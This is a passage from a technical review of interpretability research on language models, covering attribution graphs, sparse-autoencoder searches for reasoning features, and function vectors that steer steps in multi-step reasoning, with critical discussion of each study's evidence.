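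predicted MLP output at layer l = D₁₋ₗa₁ + D₂₋ₗa₂ + … + Dₗ₋ₗaₗ

Here aₖ lists the strengths of the features that read at layer k, and Dₖ₋ₗ is the matrix that converts them into a contribution at layer l. Substituting these predictions for all the MLP layers gives a replacement model. The best replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test excluded easy tokens by using only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

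To study a particular prompt, the researchers add back the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs at every layer and token. They also freeze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream. The result, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the original output on that prompt. Its features then affect one another linearly. If feature s has strength aₛ, its contribution to feature t is

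edge from s to t = aₛwₛₜ

where wₛₜ combines every direct route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A feature's total input, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges. The graph has nodes for the features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so the researchers keep the nodes and edges that most influence the output, usually about a tenth of the nodes.

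The replacement matches the original model's output exactly on the prompt because the errors make up for any difference, so it may still work differently inside. The researchers therefore calculate two scores. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that does not come from errors. The replacement score is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that never passes through an error. If a path has two steps and a fifth of the input at each step comes from errors, completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

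Cross-layer transcoders do better mainly on the second score because their paths are shorter. For one prompt, an analogy about capitals, their average path had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders at each layer. The separate transcoders produced a chain of seven features for "Copenhagen", each activating the next, while the cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in the first layer.

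The shorter path is easier to read but may be wrong. In the same example, features for Copenhagen and Denmark seem to strengthen each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph cannot show. The sparsity penalty encourages such omissions because one early feature that writes to many layers incurs a smaller penalty than a new feature at every step. An intermediate step that appears in a graph and is confirmed by an intervention is therefore good evidence that the model uses that step, but a step's absence from the graph is only weak evidence that the model skipped it.

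### From Dallas through Texas to Austin

A companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to a two-step question. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin, or it could first identify Texas and then its capital.

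In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital features together promote "Austin". A second path connects Dallas with Austin more directly. The researchers grouped related features by hand before testing them, so each step described here stands for several features.

In the original model, suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened those for naming a capital but left the Texas features largely unchanged.

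In the most direct test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the intermediate step by suppressing the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activating California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". Dallas was still in the prompt, so an association between Dallas and Austin cannot explain the new answer. The result shows that later parts of the model use the representation of the state, but not how much the two-step route normally contributes compared with the shortcut. Some replacements that were not US states needed a stronger intervention.

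### Adding 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku splits into paths that estimate the sum and a path that finds its last digit. On the estimating paths, one feature responds to a number near 36 plus a number near 60 and activates a feature for sums near 92. On the last-digit path, a feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

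Ameisen and colleagues call the combined features, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", lookup-table features, and explain why the network needs them. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a sum of one part g that depends on the first number, another part h that depends on the second, and a constant c. A single feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But

(g(1) + h(4) + c) + (g(2) + h(3) + c) = (g(1) + h(3) + c) + (g(2) + h(4) + c)

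If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right is too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. A feature for the sum must therefore take input from features that already combine particular pairs of numbers.

Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, when the same pattern would give 92. The evidence that the paths are separate is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact arithmetic within them.

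The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, where the year follows from the journal's volume number and founding date, replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The model thus reuses this part of the circuit in text that contains no explicit addition problem. When asked how it got 95, however, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which does not appear in the graph.

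### How often the graphs explain an answer

Lindsey and colleagues report gaining satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples, including Dallas and the addition problem, are successes, so they are not typical cases. The researchers judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, so the figure does not measure accuracy.

The intervention tests are also weaker than they first appear. The researchers usually push features well below zero instead of switching them off, change whole groups at once, and choose the layers where the effect is largest. They also fix the layers up to a chosen point, so some of the predicted effects in those layers occur by design. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

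A broader check gave moderately good results. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the original and replacement models in the same way, the changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Agreement worsened sharply over further layers, so long chains of features are less reliable than single links.

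A feature may also be too narrow for the behaviour of interest. The researchers collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active in all twelve. A graph for one of these prompts can therefore be correct without describing how the model usually produces that word.

### Putting attention back

Freezing the attention patterns leaves unexplained why the model attends to particular words, which was one of the main things that earlier circuit analysis explained. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph connects the first "Sally" directly to the answer but does not show why the model attended to that word, which an induction head accounts for.

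Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to attention. If features with strengths aᵢ and directions vᵢ are active at the token from which a head attends (the query), and features with strengths bⱼ and directions uⱼ at the token to which it attends (the key), then the head's attention score for the pair of tokens is

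score = sum over all pairs of aᵢbⱼ(vᵢᵀWuⱼ) + terms for constants and errors

where W is the head's matrix for comparing queries with keys. Each pair of features makes its own contribution to the score. The method also calculates how much each head contributes to an edge in the graph, so it restores heads to the explanation.

In the sentence about Aunt Sally, an earlier set of heads marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially those of aunts or uncles. Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of 3–10% of the heads stopped the copying, and the model instead predicted common names for aunts. The remaining heads can compensate by changing where they attend, which is another example of self-repair. When the researchers prevented this, removing the feature from fewer than half as many heads was enough.

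When the model completes the French version of "The opposite of 'small' is", features for "opposite" at the query affect where the relevant heads attend. Suppressing these features made the model give words similar to "small" instead of "grand". A task feature can therefore act by directing attention, an effect that Kharlapenko and colleagues excluded by fixing the attention patterns.

One drawback of the extension is the number of feature pairs to consider, which reaches 10,000 for a single head when 100 features are active at each of two tokens. The researchers also had to use SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, because the number of possible routes through several heads grows exponentially with the distance between transcoder features. With these SAEs, the effects through MLP layers are no longer linear.

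### Open models and the choice of unit

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made attribution graphs available for models that anyone can download. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, several groups have since built versions for models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B and reproduced many of the original findings.

Later work has mostly extended the method to new uses. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a Gemma 3 model that takes both images and text. People then derive the final circuits from the graphs. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and combines the results into graphs for whole sentences. Freezing attention is still common. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) states that its direct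 effects are exact but omit the influence of features on attention patterns.

Improvements to the transcoders have so far been modest. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers. At 360 active features per token, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 compared with fixing the number for each layer.

In all this work, features change the unit of circuit analysis but not the method. Marks and colleagues ran the same search with neurons as nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues note that their procedure also works with neurons or ordinary transcoders. Researchers also still have to choose how to ablate. Marks and colleagues used averages and Kharlapenko and colleagues used zeros, so their faithfulness scores are not strictly comparable.

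Researchers have not settled whether features are the best unit for circuits. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features gave more interpretable and more complete graphs than neurons did. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits can be sparse without a learned dictionary. If so, researchers could avoid the dictionary's reconstruction errors, though a small set of neurons may still be harder to interpret.

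Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. In one attribution graph, five heads accounted for 80% of the effect, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. Over ten graphs, the sparse model needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90%. The number of heads that appear to share a task therefore depends partly on how the model was trained, even when the circuit's nodes are features.

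## Searching for reasoning features with sparse autoencoders

Feature circuits and attribution graphs are hard to apply to long written reasoning, so several groups have tried the simpler approach of looking for individual SAE features that are active whenever a model reasons. Researchers could use such features to detect reasoning or steer with them to strengthen it.

Researchers usually search for reasoning features contrastively, by collecting text with and without reasoning and picking the features whose activity differs most between the two. But the two kinds of text also differ in vocabulary and style. A feature that only detects the word "wait" would separate them well, because reasoning models often write "wait" before correcting themselves.

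### Scoring features by reasoning words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, deliberately started from such words. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1 8B that DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by its larger R1 model. They compared word frequencies in R1's reasoning with those in reference solutions to the same problems, and removed words that are common in books. From the rest they chose ten words that they associate with uncertainty, exploration and reflection. Their examples of such vocabulary include "perhaps", "alternatively" and "however".

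They then trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 and gave each feature a score:

ReasonScoreᵢ = pᵢ × Hᵢ^α − qᵢ

Here pᵢ is feature i's share of all feature activity near the ten reasoning words, from two tokens before to three tokens after, and qᵢ is its share on all other tokens. Hᵢ is 1 if the feature is equally active around all ten words and 0 if it is active around only one. The researchers set α to 0.7. Suppose a feature accounts for 0.4% of the activity near the reasoning words and 0.1% elsewhere. If it is equally active around all ten words, its score is 0.3%. If it is equally active around only two of them, Hᵢ is about 0.30 and the score falls to about 0.07%.

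The researchers inspected the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection. The score selects for activity near reasoning words, so that activity is not independent evidence that the features matter. The evidence for that comes from steering and from comparing models before and after reasoning training.

### Steering with the selected features

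Galichin and colleagues first steered with each of the 46 features on MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems. Nine features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four. The researchers then tested the nine best, plus one feature that shortened the model's answers, on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems from an American school competition, and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. The model answered each question four times, and its most common answer was scored. The published table covers seven of the ten features.

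| Feature added | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Thousands of tokens per MATH-500 problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 3.9 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 3.4 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 4.1 |
| 16441 | 60.0% | 95.0% | 54.0% | 4.1 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 4.7 |
| 25953 | 60.0% | 94.2% | 53.0% | 4.2 |
| 46691 | 56.7% | 94.2% | 54.0% | 4.2 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 3.6 |

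Six of the seven features improved all three scores, but the gains are small. The largest, on AIME 2024, was from 16 to 20 correct answers. The MATH-500 gains partly reflect selection, since the researchers chose most of these features for doing well on that benchmark. All seven features also share one baseline, so a baseline run that scored low by chance would make them all look helpful.

Galichin and colleagues suggest that steering prolongs the model's thinking and that longer thinking accompanies better performance. Steering feature 16778 produced 14–21% more tokens on each of the three benchmarks, which is consistent with this. Feature 61104 is an exception, because steering it gave the largest gain on AIME 2024 but slightly shortened the reasoning on all three benchmarks.

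The study reports no comparison with random features, so the gains might not be specific to reasoning features. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) uses a better design. On multi-step arithmetic problems, it compares steering with a feature for expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", to steering with randomly chosen conversational and non-conversational features.

### Before and after reasoning training

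To find out when the features arise, Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on the original Llama-3.1 8B's activations on ordinary text. They then continued training it after switching to the reasoning model, to reasoning text, or to both. They counted a feature as present if any direction in the new dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that feature.

| Model | Text | Present, of the top 200 | Present, of the 46 |
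|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 6% | 0% |
| Reasoning | Ordinary | 9% | 0% |
| Original | Reasoning | 17% | 4% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning | 73–78% | 51–60% |

The last row gives ranges because the model and the text can be changed in either order. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the features emerge only with reasoning training. The best evidence for this is the original model's 4% on reasoning text, which suggests that training changed how the model represents such text. The reasoning model's 0% on ordinary text is weaker evidence, because an SAE can hardly learn features for reasoning from text that contains little of it.

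We would expect part of the jump in the last row for any feature, because it is the only row where the model and the text both match those the SAE was trained on. Running the same comparison on features unrelated to reasoning would show how much of the jump is specific to reasoning features. The researchers acknowledge another limitation, that fine-tuning may rotate a direction past the 0.7 threshold without removing it.

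These experiments support only the conclusion that reasoning training gives a model new directions that are active around words of doubt and revision, and that adding some of them may help it slightly. Later work has sometimes claimed more. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning changes reasoning models, cites ReasonScore as direct evidence that sparse features can expose internal reasoning mechanisms.

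### Swapping features between two kinds of prompt

Patching tests the features' effect on an answer more directly than benchmark scores do. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) gave Pythia-70M and the much larger Pythia-2.8B the same school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, using two prompts for each problem. One prompt contained only the problem, while the other, a chain-of-thought prompt, put three examples with step-by-step solutions before it.

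The researchers replaced the strengths of up to 256 features at a time in the plain run with those from the chain-of-thought run, at the last token of the prompt in layer 2. They chose either the features that differed most between the runs or a random set, then measured the change in the log probability of the correct answer.

The swap helped in Pythia-2.8B. With the larger of two dictionaries, two top-ranked features were enough to raise the answer's log probability by more than 3.2, making it about 25 times as likely. The answer may still be improbable, since the study measured probabilities and not the number of problems solved. In Pythia-70M, the same swap had no reliable benefit and often did harm.

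Randomly chosen features often worked better than the top-ranked ones in the larger model. Chen and colleagues report that the model's confidence in correct answers rose from 1.2 to 4.3, which appears to be the difference between the two ways of choosing features. They conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features rather than concentrated in a few strong ones. If so, searching for the individual features that differ most would miss much of it.

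This would be important evidence for a distributed representation, but the experiment has several weaknesses. The paper describes the random features in one place as a sample from the whole dictionary and in another as a sample of active features. Because the code is sparse, most features are zero in both runs, so swapping a random sample from the whole dictionary should have had little effect. The researchers also trained a separate SAE for each kind of prompt, so feature 500 in one dictionary need not correspond to feature 500 in the other, and the published method includes no step for matching them.

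The swap also happens before the model has written any reasoning. The chain-of-thought prompt adds three worked examples to the plain one, so the transferred features may represent the layout of the answers or the kind of problem, as a function vector would. The result is therefore evidence about how the model prepares for a task more than about how it carries out the steps of a deduction.

### Inserting cue words into ordinary text

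Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, try to falsify the claim that contrastively selected features represent reasoning. They require a genuine reasoning feature to be much more active on reasoning than on other text, to stay inactive on non-reasoning text that contains phrases typical of reasoning, and to respond the same way when a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the logic.

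They took reasoning passages from two datasets, one of hard maths problems and one of general questions, and ordinary passages from the Pile, a large collection of web text and other writing. Each passage had up to 64 tokens. For every feature they recorded the highest activation in each passage and computed Cohen's d:

d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation

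They kept the 100 features with the highest d. In the main experiments, the average d of these features was between 0.68 and 1.04, so they separated the two kinds of text.

Next, the researchers found the words and short phrases on which each feature was most active and inserted a few into ordinary passages, for example by putting three tokens at the start. They tried eight ways of doing this and kept the strongest effect, again measured by Cohen's d. They repeated the procedure in 22 configurations, covering six models and various layers, datasets and rankings. The table gives the results for some of these configurations on the maths dataset.

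| Model and layer | Large effect (d ≥ 0.8) | Medium or large (d ≥ 0.5) | Any effect (d ≥ 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23% | 29% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 17 | 58% | 71% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46% | 58% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, layer 16 | 37% | 55% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 2% | 20% | 56% |

Ma and colleagues report that 45–90% of the candidate features respond to a few inserted tokens. This range covers the 14 main configurations. In the other configurations, the figure was 43% for Gemma 2 9B on the general questions, and 95% and 96% for two alternative ways of ranking features in Gemma 3 4B.

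The range also includes weak effects. If activations followed a normal distribution, a passage with inserted tokens would activate the feature more than an unaltered one in about 56% of random pairs at an effect size of 0.2 and 71% at 0.8, compared with 50% by chance. When only large effects count, inserted tokens explain 23–66% of the features in the main configurations. This is still a serious problem for contrastive selection, but much smaller than the full range suggests.

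Inserted tokens do not always reproduce a feature's full response to reasoning. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the median activation was 26 on ordinary text, 69 with insertions and 144 on reasoning text, so for a typical feature the inserted tokens supplied only about a third of the difference between ordinary and reasoning text. The average activation rose from 417 to 550 with insertions, close to the 558 on reasoning text, but a few very active features dominate these averages.

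The test shows that inserting a word is enough to activate the feature, but not that the feature represents only that word. A reader who sees "wait" at the start of an unrelated paragraph may expect a change of mind, and a model may do something similar.

### Counterexamples from another language model

Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, to test up to 20 features per configuration that had not responded to inserted tokens. Gemini was given passages that activated a feature and proposed a pattern the feature might detect. It then wrote ordinary text that contained the pattern, and paraphrases of the reasoning passages that avoided it. An ordinary text was a counterexample if it produced more than half of the feature's maximum activation on reasoning text, and a paraphrase was one if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples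 of each kind, and then gave a verdict on the feature.

None of the 248 features in the main experiments passed, and 236 of Gemini's verdicts were high-confidence. Another 117 features from Llama-3.1 8B and the two Gemma 2 models also failed.

In the published examples from Gemma 3 4B, one feature was active on passages in which the model writes what it needs to do first and what it will do next. It was also strongly active on advice that hikers crossing a mountain pass "first need to navigate the steep ridge". Another feature was active on a worked subtraction problem about stickers that began "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers", but inactive on a paraphrase that began "Solving the sticker problem requires basic arithmetic" and described the same subtraction.

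Both features evidently depend on style, but it is more debatable whether they fail to represent reasoning. The advice to hikers orders actions towards a goal, which many people would call planning. The original text about stickers works out which operation to use, while the paraphrase keeps the arithmetic but presents the method as already settled. A feature for working something out could reasonably respond to the original but not the paraphrase.

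The test is also adversarial. Gemini could try five new ordinary texts and five new paraphrases per round, up to 50 of each per feature, and needed only three successes with each. These successes show that exceptions exist but not how common they are. Ma and colleagues do not report running a comparable test on a well-understood feature, such as the one for Arabic script. If such features also failed, the result would be stronger evidence about the difficulty of the test than about reasoning.

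Still, the finding is a problem for the features that Galichin and colleagues describe. Ma and colleagues used that team's SAE for the DeepSeek model, and 77% of their candidate features on the maths dataset responded to inserted tokens. They ranked features by Cohen's d rather than ReasonScore, so they did not directly test the 46 features from Galichin and colleagues. But ReasonScore selects features that are active around particular words, so there is little reason to expect those 46 to depend less on vocabulary.

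### What steering adds

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with its top three features from the maths dataset, using the same formula and strength as Galichin and colleagues.

| Feature added | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper's abstract describes these changes as minimal, but in the table two features cut the GPQA score by roughly half or more, to below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that scores below chance has probably stopped giving valid answers, so the vectors may have been strong enough to disrupt generation in general. The AIME scores are again noisy, since the fall from 26.7% to 10.0% is a difference of five problems.

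Neither steering experiment settles what a feature represents. Ma and colleagues argue that a feature for "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often, which might lead it to check its work even if the feature contains no information about checking. Conversely, a feature that takes part in reasoning could worsen the model's performance when a researcher doubles the feature's maximum strength.

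The effects of removing features are no easier to interpret. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) suppressed each of the three most active features while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was reasoning. The model put its final answer in the required box at most 10% as often as before, used much less mathematical notation and wrote two to five and a half times as much text. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning and formatting depend on overlapping features. But they chose the features for their overall activity, and removing any very active direction could disrupt a model's output. They also report no accuracy scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much reasoning survived.

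### Why sparsity can favour a cue

Ma and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why SAEs might find cue words more easily than reasoning. They model the activation during reasoning as

h = av + bg

where v is the direction of a cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g stands for everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another, and b sets its size. It is random, spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions and has an average squared length of 1. The dictionary contains exactly these k directions, all at right angles, so without a sparsity penalty it would reconstruct h perfectly.

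With an L1 penalty of weight λ, the best code moves each coordinate λ/2 closer to zero and sets those smaller than λ/2 in magnitude to zero. The cue has a single coordinate, so its strength is a − λ/2 for any k. The variation has k − 1 coordinates, each with a typical size of b/√(k − 1). As k grows, the same variation is spread over more coordinates, so each is typically smaller and more of them fall below the threshold.

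The theorem says that the share of the variation's squared length that survives in the code is, on average, at most

Ψ(u) = √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

The quantity u is the threshold in standard deviations of one coordinate. The proof also contains an exact formula for the share, which is well below the bound. For λ/b = 0.5:

| Directions of variation (k − 1) | u | Bound on the share that survives | Exact share |
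|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| 144 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

If the cue is as strong as the variation (a = b), the cue's strength falls from b to 0.75b. The cue keeps 56% of its squared length in every row of the table, while the variation nearly disappears.

The mathematics is sound, but the model assumes much of the conclusion. In the model, the variation averages to zero, so the cue is the only thing that all pieces of reasoning share. If reasoning also had a shared direction of its own, the penalty would treat that direction exactly like the cue, and the code would keep both. The theorem therefore explains how an SAE could keep a cue and lose the rest, but it is not evidence that reasoning lacks a common direction.

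Real SAEs also learn their dictionaries, and could assign a feature to any pattern that recurs often enough. Ma and colleagues describe the model as a simplified motivation for their experiments. They also prove a version for TopK, where the surviving share is at most K(2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2)/(k − 1) for K active features and k directions. With ten active features, this bound is 0.93 for 144 directions, which rules out almost nothing, and 0.02 for 10,000.

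### Single features and distributed reasoning

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. They leave open the possibility that a feature could combine a cue with some aspect of reasoning, or that many features could represent reasoning together. The theorem suggests the second possibility, because the variation it describes exists in the activations and is lost only in the sparse code.

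The requirement that a feature be specific to reasoning also excludes many features that reasoning uses. The Texas features that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to identify Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas would fail every test for a reasoning feature, because they are active on any text about Texas. Contrastive searches look for a general sign that reasoning is under way, so their failure is little evidence about whether attribution graphs can find the contents of particular steps.

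Ma and colleagues measured activations on finished passages of up to 64 tokens, so their results concern how models represent reasoning in text that they read. A model can detect that a passage contains a deduction without performing the deduction.

### Backtracking without the word "wait"

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) later tested more directly whether features can follow a type of reasoning when the usual words are missing. They argue that ordinary SAEs favour surface details because they have to reconstruct the activation at every token. They instead trained SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B-Base activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, and compared these with two ordinary SAEs.

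The researchers looked for one feature for each of five patterns, including planning, cause and effect, and backtracking, which means revising an earlier choice after an obstacle or new information. A language model wrote 500 passages for each pattern. The researchers then tested the chosen features on rewritten passages. Some kept the pattern without its typical words, and others kept the words without the pattern. In the second kind, "wait" might appear only as a request to stay by a door.

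When the words were missing, the best feature from averaged passages detected 66% of the cases of backtracking, while both ordinary SAEs detected less than 5%. The researchers had set the detection thresholds to allow false alarms on up to 5% of unrelated text, so the ordinary features did no better than chance. This agrees with Ma and colleagues about ordinary SAEs, but also suggests that a single feature can track a type of reasoning beyond its vocabulary if the SAE processes longer stretches of text.

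The design of the comparison somewhat favours the new method. The researchers rewrote passages to remove or keep words that activated the ordinary SAEs, but did not do the same for words that activated the new ones. On the original passages, one of the ordinary SAEs detected the most reasoning. Wang and colleagues defend the design by arguing that someone searching for examples of reasoning would want to find those without obvious cue words.

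The overall score for the five patterns is less impressive than the result for backtracking. It averages two rates: how often a pattern is detected when its cue words are removed, and how often a passage is correctly rejected when only the cue words remain. A feature that is never active would score 50%, because it would miss every real case but reject every false one. The two ordinary SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%. Three SAEs that reconstruct the average of one passage and also predict the average of a neighbouring passage scored between 59.2% and 64.0%.

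Besides using longer passages, researchers may be able to find features that do not depend on particular words by comparing languages. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for features that are active on the same problems in at least four of six languages, which rules out dependence on the vocabulary of one language. The most consistent ones marked the punctuation before an answer, the verb that introduces it ("is", "ist", "es") or the start of a new step, so a feature can evidently be independent of any one language's words and still represent only the format of a solution. The study selected features at the token just before the answer, where such markers are common, so other features might be shared elsewhere in the reasoning.

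## Function vectors and steering vectors in multi-step reasoning

Researchers can look for vectors that trigger individual reasoning steps, such as adding up distances or checking an answer, instead of a general sign of reasoning. Several groups have tried to extend function vectors in this way from one-word answers to long written solutions.

### A vector for each step of an algorithm

*AlgoTrace* (Lippl, McGee and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. It also uses logic puzzles, AIME competition maths and pathfinding through a tree of connected rooms. The main models are Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained further on reasoning. Some tests also use Llama and Qwen models.

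The researchers recorded Phi-4's activations in layer 17 at every token of written solutions and grouped them into 50 clusters by similarity. GPT-4o labeled each cluster after reading 50 of its tokens, each with the 15 tokens on either side. Separate clusters cover choosing the nearest unvisited city, proposing a new route, adding up distances, comparing routes and giving the final answer. Of 46 clusters in Phi-4-Reasoning's solutions, eight had little to do with algorithms and mostly captured punctuation, labels and similar patterns.

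The vector for a step is the average output of 35 attention heads over all the tokens in its cluster. These are about 2% of Phi-4's 1,600 heads, as in the original work on function vectors. Lippl and colleagues chose them by their causal effect on six word tasks, including opposites and capitals. If the vectors work, the heads that carry simple tasks also carry something about steps in longer reasoning. But this selection could miss heads that matter only for reasoning.

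### What the vectors change

To test the vectors, the researchers gave Phi-4 a partial solution that already contained some random routes, then injected one vector while the model continued. They tried six layers and a range of strengths, and reported the largest effect. Each behaviour increased most with a vector from a matching cluster.

The table compares these best results with two stricter tests. One used layer 17 and the same strength for every vector. The other replaced each vector with an artificial one that makes the same 100 tokens most likely when the output layer decodes it. In the two timing rows, a negative number means the behaviour came sooner.

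| Vector | Behaviour | Best setting | Fixed setting | Artificial vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest city | Share of nearest-city routes | +56% | +1% | +21% |
| New route | Number of different routes | +144% | +58% | +62% |
| Add distances | Time to first sum | −87% | −86% | −72% |
| Final answer | Time to final answer | −82% | −61% | −16% |
| Compare or verify (1) | Comparison words | +1,104% | +31% | +2,459% |
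| Compare or verify (2) | Verification words | +707% | −26% | +72% |

The vectors for new routes, distances and final answers still work at the fixed setting. Lippl and colleagues report that the only exception is the nearest-city vector, which works better in earlier layers. However, every vector they added at that setting also made verification words rarer.

The artificial vectors test whether a vector only makes certain words more likely. That explains little of the effect on final answers. For comparison words, the artificial vector did better than the real one, so the real one may work largely by making those words more likely.

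### Eliciting a step and improving the answer

None of these measures shows whether the routes became shorter. Choosing the nearest city is a rule of thumb, and following it more often can help or hurt. In the six-city problem that Lippl and colleagues publish as their prompt, the rule gives this route when it starts at city 0:

0 → 5 → 4 → 1 → 3 → 2 → 0, with length 37 + 26 + 28 + 27 + 32 + 45 = 195

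No route is shorter. But the same rule starting at city 1 gives

1 → 3 → 5 → 4 → 2 → 0 → 1, with length 27 + 31 + 26 + 38 + 45 + 44 = 211

Both count equally as nearest-city routes, so a higher share of such routes says nothing about the quality of the answer.

A strong intervention can also suppress other steps in the solution. At the setting that produced the most verification words, the model wrote 98% fewer different routes, and its first sum of distances came almost four times as late. It could still check routes from the earlier text, but it had largely stopped looking for better ones. The vector for adding distances, at its own best setting, eliminated new routes, while the nearest-city vector reduced the number of routes by only 4%.

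### Combining and transferring steps

Lippl and colleagues tested vector addition on two small graph tasks. In one, the model reads a path such as "T-P-Q-V" and returns its last node, V. In the other, it reads two nodes with rewards, such as "M:100 vs S:44", and returns the one with the higher reward. The combined task lists two paths and several rewards and asks which path's last node has the higher reward. If the paths end in A and V, and the rewards are 65 for A, 15 for V and 75 for Y, the answer is A.

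In Llama-3-8B, adding the two vectors without examples nearly matched the model's performance with examples. The same addition worked in some of the other models tested (Phi-4, Phi-4-Reasoning and three Qwen models) and failed in others. Because the combined task has a one-token answer, success shows that two conditions can apply to one choice, but not that a sum of vectors can make a model carry out two steps in order.

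A test within longer reasoning gave clearer evidence of transfer. The researchers extracted vectors for returning the first or last node of a path from few-shot prompts. They injected them into Phi-4 as it solved travelling-salesman problems, just after it had written a route. The first-node vector made the model mention the first city more often (p < 10⁻⁶), while the last-node vector did not (p = 0.74). Likewise, only the last-node vector increased mentions of the last city. A vector from a one-step task can therefore influence a specific choice midway through a long solution.

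Vectors transferred from competition maths had less specific effects. Those for solving equations, verification, planning the final answer and spatial reasoning all made Phi-4 write more routes and more nearest-city routes. Since vectors for four different steps had the same effect, they may all push the model towards longer or more careful solutions. The researchers did not compare them with random vectors, so it is unclear whether even this general effect is specific to reasoning.

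### Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning

The clusters also show how the two models differ. On the travelling salesman problem, Phi-4 either tries routes exhaustively or guesses one without improving it. Phi-4-Reasoning usually starts with the nearest-city route from city 0 and then edits it. It also devotes more of its text to checking, recalling the instructions and planning the final answer. On the logic puzzles, Phi-4 tends to set individual variables to true or false, while Phi-4-Reasoning more often works out what follows if a whole clause is true.

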